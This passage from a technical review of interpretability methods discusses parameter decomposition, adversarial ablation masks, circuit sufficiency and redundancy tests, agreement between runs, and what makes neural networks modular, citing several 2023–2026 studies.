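Switching on only the important subcomponents barely changed the network's output, but it noticeably changed the attention in the first layer, where the divergence was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. This may be harmless, since the task depends on only one token's attention in the first layer. But it shows that a decomposition can reproduce the output without reproducing every intermediate step.

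Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little data, the decomposition can build a new circuit for the answers out of weights the model doesn't use on those sentences, instead of finding the model's own circuit. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that no part of an invented circuit could rely on the other parts being present.

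The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport for one athlete but had little effect on it for the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. This is a double dissociation between two facts, although the experimenters chose both in advance.

### Searching for the worst ablation

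Random masks test typical ablations, but they can miss the worst ones. Suppose that, of 100 unimportant subcomponents, 50 each raise a score by 0.01 and 50 each lower it by 0.01. With all of them on, the effects cancel, and random masks typically shift the score by about 0.03. But keeping the 50 that raise it and deleting the 50 that lower it shifts the score by 0.5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied random masking to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026) and found that well-chosen masks could make the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial decomposition therefore uses gradient ascent during training to search for masks that make the reconstruction as bad as possible, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. The masks can still weaken only what the method has marked as unimportant.

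Letting the adversary choose masks freely for each text would make the test too strict. Some interference is inevitable in superposition, so the adversary could always pick unused circuits whose noise happens to add up on that text. The evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, which lets it exploit systematic faults but not chance interference on a single text.

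They also brought back a penalty for complexity, because a rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs. The new penalty for each subcomponent is proportional to

$$F_c\log_2(1+F_c),\qquad F_c=\sum_{\text{positions}}|g_c|^p,$$

so it grows slightly faster than the number of positions where the subcomponent is needed. If one subcomponent does two jobs and each job comes up at 100 different positions, then $F_c=200$ and the penalty is about 1,530. Two subcomponents with one job each have a total penalty of about 1,332. The minimality loss alone would be 200 either way, and would give no reason to split them.

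Each matrix now also has a leftover term, equal to the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. This makes the decomposition exactly faithful, and the method always treats the leftover as unimportant. A single large transformer now predicts every subcomponent's importance from the whole network's activations.

### From subcomponents to components

A circuit that spans several layers, or has a rank above one, needs several subcomponents, which then have to be grouped. In the toy models, the experimenters could do this by eye. For larger networks, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions, choosing the grouping that gives the shortest description of which subcomponents are active. This method can't link subcomponents that work at different positions, such as those for the two steps of the copying circuit. The researchers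 seldom used the groups, because most subcomponents were interpretable by themselves.

Mayner (2026), in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a report from the AI company Goodfire, compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together. He had predicted that the best would be a measure based on output gradients, which groups subcomponents if they change the output in similar ways. He tested them on 20 published decompositions of toy networks with one to three layers, 15 from the stochastic method and five from the adversarial one. A score of 1 means that the groups match the known mechanisms perfectly, and 0 is what chance would give:

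| Basis for grouping | Average score |
|---|---|
| Joint activity | 0.99 |
| K-FAC curvature | 0.25 |
| Shuffled data | 0.00 |
| Output gradients | −0.01 |

The prediction failed completely. Joint activity had an advantage, though, because the known mechanisms were defined by input feature. Two subcomponents that handle the same feature in different layers are needed on exactly the same inputs, so their activity must match. On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions, where activity carried no useful information, output gradients scored 0.36 and joint activity scored zero.

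Grouping by joint activity also did better on a 67-million-parameter language model, where no one knows the right groups. Mayner measured how much the model's predictions changed when he kept only some of the groups, and they changed least with groups based on joint activity. In one example, the model should continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Switching on only the groups selected for this behaviour restored 99.9% of the lost score with joint activity, and essentially none with K-FAC.

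This is a problem for the digit-and-pattern network, because every mixed image contains both cues. If the network needs both rules for every image, their subcomponents will always be active together, so the method will group them into one component. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one contributor guessed that the method would struggle to separate circuits that every input uses. If either rule is enough on its own, the minimality loss may mark one of them as unimportant. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) raises this risk for redundant mechanisms in general. Adding images that contain only a digit or only a pattern should help in both cases, but it requires the experimenter to know the two rules already.

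### A whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to the same 67-million-parameter model, a four-layer transformer trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and feedforward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205 subcomponents, or about 2% of those in use.

To test whether the important subcomponents are sufficient, they measured how well the model predicted new text with various others removed. They also looked up how much of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

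| What remained | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model improves slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can represent most of the training. The important subcomponents therefore reproduce a much weaker version of the model, even though the losses look close together.

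Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second attention layer, one responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to line breaks. One pair makes the model attend to the previous few words, and removing the query half of the pair greatly reduced this attention. The behaviour is spread across several attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, so an experimenter who removed one head at a time could have missed it. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single subcomponent by hand.

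The number of subcomponents the decomposition uses appears to depend on the model rather than the settings. About 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million words or word pieces in every run, although the number available ranged from half to four times the original. Transcoders, which replace a layer with a simpler network that imitates it, used more parts whenever more were available. The decomposition also predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

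The adversarial test gave the weakest results. The researchers let the adversary take a set number of steps to find harmful masks, then measured how far the model's predictions had moved from the original ones:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly over the 50,277 entries in the model's vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 20 steps the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 steps its predictions were far worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary had weakened only parts that were supposed to be unnecessary.

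How much this matters depends on the experimenter's goal. Someone who removes a few subcomponents to break one behaviour is unlikely to choose the combination that an optimiser needed 160 steps to find. Someone who wants to combine explanations of many texts into an account of the whole model needs the unimportant parts to stay unimportant in more combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness that would take, but they think a better search during training could achieve substantially more than they have now. They already consider the adversary important for tracing circuits. In the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they question whether subnetworks that other researchers found without an adversary are faithful to the original model.

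## Testing whether the separated parts are real, complete and independent

An adversarial search is a severe test, so an experimenter would usually run several easier ones first. In the digit-and-pattern network, part A is meant to carry the digit rule and part B the pattern rule. The easiest test is to keep part A, ablate everything else and see whether the network can still label digits.

### Keeping a part and removing it

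A part is sufficient for a rule if it can apply the rule without the rest of the network. It is necessary if the rest of the network can't apply the rule without it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measure the two as

$$\text{sufficiency}=\text{Acc}(C),\qquad \text{necessity}=\text{Acc}(E\setminus C),$$

where $C$ is the part, $E$ is the whole network and Acc is accuracy on test data with only those pieces intact. The first number should be close to the whole network's accuracy, and the second should be close to chance.

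They applied these measures to circuits in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and feedforward layers. The models read a short random sequence of words, then ten unrelated words, then the start of the first sequence again, and had to supply the word that followed it the first time. In the four larger models, each circuit by itself kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to below 1%.

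A sufficiency test can make an incomplete circuit look sufficient if the experimenter keeps more of the network than the circuit itself. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the circuit's own connections. In the largest model they tested, the looser test raised the accuracy of one incomplete circuit by 85 percentage points.

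If part A fails the sufficiency test, it is probably missing something the digit rule needs. A failed necessity test is harder to interpret, since accuracy may stay high because the network never used the part or because it has another way of getting the answer. The result can also depend on the kind of ablation, so it is worth running at least two kinds. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a case in which zero ablation and resampling, a form of counterfactual ablation, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

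### Two rules, fresh data and random parts

The next test is double dissociation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues ran on ten small transformers. Each was trained on two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt indicating which to use. Under one cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in three of the four layers harmed copying but preserved recall from the table, and ablating the feedforward layers did the opposite.

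They then ran an automatic circuit search on those six networks. The circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and 58% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give about 50%. Adding the connections found only for one rule did not improve performance on the other. This is good evidence that the search can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. But the rules are not redundant, because the cue makes only one of them right at a time.

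The experimenters compared only two broad ablations in the initial check, so they were unlikely to find a dissociation by chance. A method that searches thousands of candidates needs one group of examples to find the parts, another to choose settings and a third to compute the final score. For the circuit search in language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues divided each set of 1,500 examples into groups of 1,050, 225 and 225. If a dissociation is much weaker on the third group, the search probably fitted chance patterns in the first two.

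Another control is to compare a circuit with random parts of the same size, which would also work for weight masks. Every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the language models outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This test is easy to pass, though, because they did not require the random connections to join up, and a broken path can't carry information to the output. Untrained networks and random rotations, which other researchers used to test masks and subspaces, are stricter controls.

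Discovered circuits should be compared with random circuits of closely matching size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran a circuit search on GPT-2 small under thousands of settings. The task was to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the other person mentioned earlier. The paper converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens, then measured how often two circuits led to different statements. Over circuits of all sizes, the discovered ones disagreed 73% of the time and random ones 68%, so the search looked worse than chance. Among circuits of the same size, the discovered ones disagreed 27% of the time and random ones 42%. Large random circuits touch every component of the model and so always lead to the same statement, which had made random circuits look more consistent in the first comparison.

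### Weakening a part instead of deleting it

If part A has nothing to do with patterns, weakening it by any amount or deleting any piece of it should not affect accuracy on patterns. As in parameter decomposition, the experimenter can use partial ablations to reveal effects that cancel out when the whole part is removed, and can search adversarially for the combination of partial ablations that reduces accuracy most.

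Bushnaq and colleagues note that their adversary is somewhat stricter than necessary. When several subcomponents form one component, the adversary can weaken some of them and leave the rest unchanged, although only the whole component has a meaning.

A method can get a perfect result and still miss a mechanism, because the adversary may weaken only what the method has marked as unimportant. If the network has two mechanisms that can each produce the answer alone, the method can keep one at full strength and mark the other as unimportant. The adversary can then weaken the second by any amount without changing the output.

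### When either part is enough

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a tiny example of this problem. Two attention heads serve as the two parts. Each sends the number 1 to the next step, which adds the two numbers to get $x$ and applies an activation function. Using $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ makes an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either part is active. Using $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ makes an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are. In a third version, the second head sends 1.5 instead of 1, and the next step only adds its inputs.

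| Parts left active | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only part 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only part 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part of the OR gate alone leaves the output at 1, so an experimenter who removes one part at a time might conclude that neither matters. Only removing both changes the output. In the AND gate and the sum, removing either part changes the output, so single ablations are enough to show that both parts matter.

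Chen and colleagues tried three common kinds of search on the OR gate, and none found both parts:

- A greedy search tests one connection at a time and permanently deletes those that make no difference. It deletes part 1, then finds that part 2 has become essential. If it starts with part 2, it keeps part 1 instead.
- A learned mask also keeps one part, and its random starting values determine which.
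- A gradient estimate finds neither. With both parts active, $x$ is 2, where the OR function is flat, so a small change to either part has no effect.

The first two could happen even if the search worked perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest set of connections that reproduces the output includes every input to an AND gate or a sum, but only one input to each OR gate. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would therefore leave out the duplicate.

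Testing combinations of subcomponents would reveal it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 9,972 subcomponents in use in Bushnaq and colleagues' language model form about 50 million pairs, and a network with three routes to an answer would require testing triples.

Starting with everything ablated and restoring one part at a time takes less computation. Restoring either part of the OR gate raises the output from 0 to 1, while restoring one part of the AND gate does nothing. A part therefore belongs to an OR gate if only restoring it changes the output, to an AND gate if only removing it does, and to a sum if both do. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search and compared the results. In a language model, the OR gates they found mostly joined components with the same function, which suggests that the components back each other up, while the AND gates joined components with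 different functions.

The classification depends on where the experimenter draws the line between an effect and no effect. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, parts of sums will end up in the wrong group, so Chen and colleagues keep the same number in both. In real networks, the same two rules can also fit different categories depending on what is measured. On mixed images, the digit and pattern rules should act roughly like an OR gate for accuracy, since either rule can usually supply the label. They act more like a sum for the loss, which Vaintrob and Rimsky found rose when one rule was broken, even if the other still worked.

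With pure sets, the experimenter doesn't have to search for combinations of parts to remove. The pattern rule can't work on an image with no pattern, so removing part A alone has the same effect as removing both parts. On mixed images the experimenter has to remove parts A and B together, which also tests completeness. If accuracy falls to chance, the two parts include every route to the answer. If the network still labels many images correctly, it has another route that the method missed, as Csordás and colleagues found when their two-addition network kept working after they deleted a mask's weights from the hidden layers.

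### A network built to contain a duplicate

To see how this problem affects parameter decomposition, Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey trained a network that has to learn the same job twice. They describe it in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which is mainly about targeted decomposition, a form of decomposition that takes less compute. The method searches only for the subcomponents that a network uses on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each weight matrix in one catch-all component. During training, an adversary weakens the catch-all on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents must produce the output without it. The catch-all stays fully active on all other inputs.

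The method does well on ordinary tests. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to two lines of code that a 12-layer language model had memorised, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Ablating some of the 248 subcomponents affected only the prediction of "np", and ablating others affected only the prediction of "pd". They also exchanged the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the only pairs they tried. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code, and its other predictions hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than another ablation would be, because the decomposition's training included no such edits.

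None of this rules out a hidden copy of a part. If the method marks a duplicate as inactive, the duplicate ends up in the catch-all, where nobody will look for it. Someone trying to erase a fact from a model would then remove one copy and leave the other.

The toy model receives a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and it must output the same number. Each of its 16 possible tokens has a vector of 64 values. Either of two single-head attention layers can copy the number to the position of the equals sign, and a final 64-by-64 matrix then processes the result. During the 5,000 training steps, Vigouroux and Sharkey dropped each attention layer's contribution with probability 0.4, but never dropped both at once. Each layer therefore had to copy the number alone at least 24% of the time ($0.6\times0.4$), and the network learned to copy in both. The final matrix has no substitute,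 so it serves as a comparison.

The outputs of the two layers combine like an OR gate. Suppose that each layer adds 10 to the score of the right number and that the other 15 scores are 0. Softmax then gives the right number a probability above 99.9% with one layer or both, but only 1 in 16 with neither. A decomposition that keeps only one layer therefore reproduces the output almost exactly, with fewer parts than one that keeps both.

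Their test for a missing duplicate compares two ablations of the same subcomponent $X$. One takes place in the full network and the other in the reduced circuit, which contains only the subcomponents that the decomposition considers active. Each time they measure the extra damage,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{background without }X)-D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{background}),$$

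where the background is either the full network or the circuit. If the full network has a second copy of $X$ that the circuit lacks, removing $X$ should do little damage to the network and much more to the circuit. In the invented example, removing one layer from the full network adds about 0.0007, and removing the only layer in the circuit adds about 2.8.

The test is reliable only if removing $X$ does almost no damage to the full network and measurable damage to the circuit. The first condition means that the hidden copy makes up for nearly all of the loss. If the damage to the full network is larger, the ablation disrupts it in ways that make the two amounts of damage impossible to compare. Vigouroux and Sharkey flag a subcomponent when the damage is below 0.1 in the full network and above 0.2 in the circuit. If each layer in the example added 3 instead of 10, removing one from the full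 network would cut the probability of the right answer from 96% to 57%. The damage would be 0.41, so the test could not be used. The decomposition would then have to keep both layers, because one alone could not reproduce the original output.

In the toy model, the test flagged many attention subcomponents, so the decomposition had missed many of the duplicates. It found no sign of missing copies for numpy and pandas. For a larger decomposition of everything a four-layer model uses to predict CSS code, preliminary evidence suggested that some redundant mechanisms had ended up in the catch-all. Only a small fraction of subcomponents met both conditions, so finding no missing copies is little evidence about the rest. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the question "far from settled" and note that decompositions of whole models have the same problem.

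A method that looks for the fewest parts is therefore poorly suited to finding redundant generalisations, because the more redundant two rules are, the less it gains by keeping both. On the digit-and-pattern network, such a method might return an accurate account of the digit rule that passes every sufficiency and adversarial test, but miss the pattern rule entirely.

### How many explanations fit one network

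Redundancy is one reason why several circuits can explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for each input being 1 while the other is 0.

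They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that carried out the steps. They tested the matches by swapping activations between inputs, and both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

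When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

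These counts need some care because XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit passes by getting four cases right. Méloux and colleagues also required the circuits to be sufficient but not necessary, and some may differ only in connections that don't affect the output. Still, choosing the smallest circuit left more than one candidate, and it would be odd to reject a different algorithm because it uses one more neuron. The researchers suggest stricter criteria that would also justify leaving components out, but they acknowledge that a unique explanation may not always be needed. For someone who wants to break one rule and keep another, any separation that reliably does so may be good enough.

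Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that different circuits can be samples of one mechanism. In their largest language model, the circuits found by three searches on fresh samples of the same kind of data shared only 21–27% of their connections. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Circuits found using rare words also looked different from those found using common words, but they mostly worked on both kinds of word.

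However, two circuits can work on the same data without sharing a mechanism. For example, a digit circuit and a pattern circuit would both succeed on every mixed image. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that most of their results fit either a single mechanism with interchangeable connections or several complete mechanisms. Ablating several circuits together would distinguish these two possibilities, for the same reason as in the OR gate.

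Mahale disputes the reassuring interpretation. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published code, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The circuits scored 0.015 on a measure of whether they behaved alike, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most common conclusion, supported by 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is in the model's early layers. The next most common, supported by 28%, was that it is in the late layers.

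The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and changed the data, while Mahale changed the procedure, including the ablation and the measure of success. A third of his circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small may leave out most of the mechanism. His results come from one model and one task. They are better evidence that the choice of settings can determine the conclusion than that the model has thousands of different mechanisms.

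The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Repeating the separation

The last test is repetition. Researchers can train new networks from different random starting weights to see whether the result holds beyond one network, or rerun the method on the same network with a new random seed to see whether it finds the same parts.

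Bushnaq and colleagues did the second with their language model. For every subcomponent from one run, they found the most similar one from the other run, then averaged the cosines. The average was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the typical match is much closer than chance but far from identical. The average cosine for whole subcomponents was 0.28. This is about as expected, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines for their two directions, and $0.52\times0.48$ is 0.25.

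Transcoders trained in the usual way agreed much better, at 0.81. But Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that agreement between seeds is strong evidence for a decomposition. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than one true set of mechanisms, and a method can give consistent results without describing what the network does.

Some disagreement is harmless. Consider the 2 by 2 identity matrix again. One run might split it along the horizontal and vertical axes, and another along the two diagonals:

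$$I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both decompositions are exact, but the best match between their directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71, and between whole subcomponents it is 0.5. The sums of the subcomponents are identical, so the experimenter should compare those. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should therefore improve agreement, but in Bushnaq and colleagues' model it raised agreement only from 0.28 to 0.32.

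Vigouroux and Sharkey give further reasons why decompositions can disagree. If the chosen inputs are too narrow, two subcomponents may always be active together in the same proportions, so a run can merge them without any loss on those inputs. For the numpy and pandas prompts in the four-layer model, targeted decomposition found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same text. Two targeted runs with different seeds agreed closely on the directions that subcomponents read from, but less well on the outputs of the query and key matrices. Those outputs can rotate together without changing which words attend to which. An adversary that mixes original and reconstructed matrices should prevent this rotation, since a rotated query no longer fits the original key, but some drift seems to remain. Other disagreements are real faults, such as a run that had not finished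 training or one that produced a mechanism different from the original model's but with the same output.

New seeds also test only one source of variation. In Mahale's study, fixing the measure of success lowered the rate of conflicting conclusions from 73% to 59%, while fixing the random sample of prompts hardly changed it. Repeating a search with ten seeds but the same settings could therefore give consistent results that other reasonable settings would overturn.

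Disagreement between runs may be informative when rules are redundant, because the starting values of a learned mask can decide which of two duplicates it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend combining several runs by keeping the connections that appear in most of them, which works well when the runs are noisy estimates of one mechanism. This could fail on the digit-and-pattern network. If half the runs found the digit rule and half found the pattern rule, neither rule's connections would appear in most runs, and the method would discard both rules.

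## What makes a solution modular or distributed

Two networks can learn the same tasks but differ in how separable those tasks are within them. For example, the tasks were separable at the level of neurons in Saha and colleagues' softplus networks but not in their tanh networks. An experimenter who knew what causes such differences could train networks that are easier to separate, and could more easily judge whether a failed separation is due to the network or the method.

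### Which combinations occur in the data

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions under which each neuron in a layer will carry only one source. A source is a quantity that varies across the data, such as the digit evidence $a$ or the pattern evidence $b$. Earlier work had shown that neurons specialise if the sources are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Dorrell and colleagues prove that a much weaker condition is enough, which depends mainly on which extreme values of the sources can occur together.

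Their model stores the sources $\mathbf{s}$ in activations $\mathbf{z}$ that cannot be negative, and must be able to recover them exactly:

$$\mathbf{z}=W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}\ge0,\qquad \mathbf{s}=W_{\text{out}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}.$$

The aim is to find the way of doing this that uses the least energy, defined as the average of $\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the squared weights. ReLUs and weight decay put similar pressures on ordinary networks.

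Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A neuron that carries only $s_1$ needs a bias of 1 to keep $s_1+1$ from going negative, and a neuron that carries only $s_2$ needs the same, so their squared biases add up to 2. A mixed neuron has activation $s_1+s_2+b$. If both sources can be −1 at once, $b$ has to be 2, and its square is 4. The rest of the energy is the same in both cases, so the specialised neurons use less energy. But if the sum of the sources never falls below −1.2, $b$ can be 1.2. Its square is 1.44, so the mixed neuron uses less energy. This holds whenever the lowest sum is above $-\sqrt2$, or about −1.41.

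The general condition covers any number of sources and allows them to be correlated. Let each source have an average of zero and a minimum of $-m_j$, with a maximum at least as far from zero. The neurons specialise if and only if

$$\Big(\min \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{s}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\ne k}w_jw_k\langle s_js_k\rangle>\sum_j (w_jm_j)^2$$

for every set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that mixes two or more sources. The minimum is over the dataset and the angle brackets denote an average.

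For the two uncorrelated sources, the neurons specialise if a circle of radius 1 fits inside the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. The circle fits inside a full square. Removing every point where $|s_1|+|s_2|$ is above 1.5 cuts off all four corners and makes the sources dependent, because when $s_1$ is −1, $s_2$ has to be between −0.5 and 0.5. But the circle still fits, so the neurons still specialise. If the cut is at 1.2 instead, the circle doesn't fit and the neurons mix the sources.

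Correlation between two sources does not always make neurons mix them. Suppose both sources take only the values 1 and −1 and match in 95% of examples, a correlation of 0.9. All four combinations still occur, so the neurons specialise. If the sources match in every example, only two combinations occur and the neurons mix the sources.

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition on many small datasets, including one where removing a single data point changed the best solution from specialised to mixed. They then tested networks that the theory does not cover. In one task, a ReLU network received an image with one bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied there. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the neurons mix, but removing diagonal combinations did not. Without the limits on energy and negative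 activations, the hidden layer did not specialise even when the two answers were independent.

The theory also fits two experiments on brain cells that track an animal's position. In one, the cells kept responding to position alone after the experimenters introduced rewards, while in the other they responded to a mix of position and reward. In the second experiment, the rewards were at only a few fixed places on a given day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks on simulated rooms and found that position and reward stayed in separate neurons until every room had fixed reward sites.

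In the digit-and-pattern images, the digit evidence and pattern evidence for the label 7 are always high or low together, so two of the four possible combinations are missing. The theory therefore suggests that neurons will mix the cues, but doesn't guarantee it, because a classifier has to produce a label and needn't preserve both sources. Images with conflicting cues would supply the missing combinations, but the experimenter would have to choose which cue sets their label, and the rules would no longer be redundant.

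The rules could still be separated even if individual neurons mixed them. In Dorrell and colleagues' model, a linear readout can always recover each source, so an invertible map could separate the sources however the neurons mix them. The theory predicts modularity only at the level of neurons. By contrast, the factored codes that transformers learned for five hidden processes occupied separate subspaces.

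Neurons can also look mixed when they aren't. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded the position of one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have found neurons that seemed to respond to both but in fact responded to the third. Similarly, a neuron that seems to serve two known rules might serve a third that nobody has identified.

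A changing goal can also make networks modular. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to design small logic circuits and neural networks. The networks became modular when the goal switched every few generations between different combinations of the same subgoals, but usually not when the goal stayed fixed.

### Addition and multiplication in one transformer

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer to add and multiply the same two numbers modulo 97. The two operations share the whole network except for their output heads, each a matrix of 128 × 97 weights. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Multiplying these numbers is therefore addition modulo 96 with the numbers in another order, so a network could use circles for both operations.

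Xu treated each head as one long vector and found that the cosine between them stayed below 0.08 in size, approaching zero by the end of training. He or she takes this as evidence that the operations are geometrically separate at the readout. It is weak evidence. Each vector has 12,416 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{12{,}416}$, or 0.009. Heads with no particular relationship would therefore look orthogonal as well. Orthogonal heads can even read exactly the same activations:

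$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

have a cosine of zero when written out as vectors, but both use the whole plane.

Other tests led Xu to conclude that the solution is spread through all the weights. Multiplying the change in the weights since the start of training by 0.95 or 1.05 reduced accuracy to about 1%, which is chance level. Keeping only the largest half of the changes did the same, though these made up 99.3% of the total squared change. So did keeping only the 64 strongest of the 128 rank-one components of each matrix's change.

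These tests are harsher than they sound. If $\theta_0$ is the list of starting weights, then

$$\theta_0+0.95\,(\theta-\theta_0)=0.95\,\theta+0.05\,\theta_0,$$

so the first test mixes some of the random starting weights back in. The second returns half the weights to their random starting values, whereas ordinary pruning would set them to zero. Weight decay may have removed most of those starting values during training, in which case restoring them would add a lot of noise.

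Fragility also doesn't show whether the operations are separable, because two circuits with no weights in common would both fail if an experimenter disturbed every weight in the network. Showing separability requires a double dissociation, and none of these tests checks for one. Csordás and colleagues looked for a double dissociation between addition and multiplication and didn't find one, but the two operations shared their outputs in that network.

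Weight decay affected how the tasks interacted. With a weight decay of 1.0, the gradients for addition and multiplication had cosines of 0.24 to 0.38, so training on either task would change the weights in partly similar ways. With 0.5, the cosines ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. Xu used three random seeds per setting, so small differences are weak evidence.

### Charging for long connections

An experimenter can also add a term to the loss that makes modular solutions cheaper. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, start from the observation that neither the usual loss nor weight decay changes if the neurons in a layer trade places and take their weights with them. Ordinary training therefore has no reason to keep related neurons together. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position and charges for the length of its connections:

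$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two connected neurons, and a similar term penalises biases. A weight of 0.5 across four units of distance adds the same penalty as a weight of 2 across one unit. Gradient descent can't move a neuron to a better position, so every few hundred steps the method swaps pairs of neurons if this shortens the connections.

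On a task with two outputs that depended on different inputs, the network split visibly into two halves, with a modest rise in loss from 0.0058 to 0.0074. A network trained to add modulo 59 developed three branches, two of which arranged the numbers in circles. Removing one branch reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch.

The branches behave like the circles in other modular-addition networks, where each adds some evidence and the total is enough. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but losing one of three reliable voters would do little harm, whereas the branches are not redundant. The network is still modular in its wiring, and its parts are visible in a diagram.

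### Noise that grows with activity

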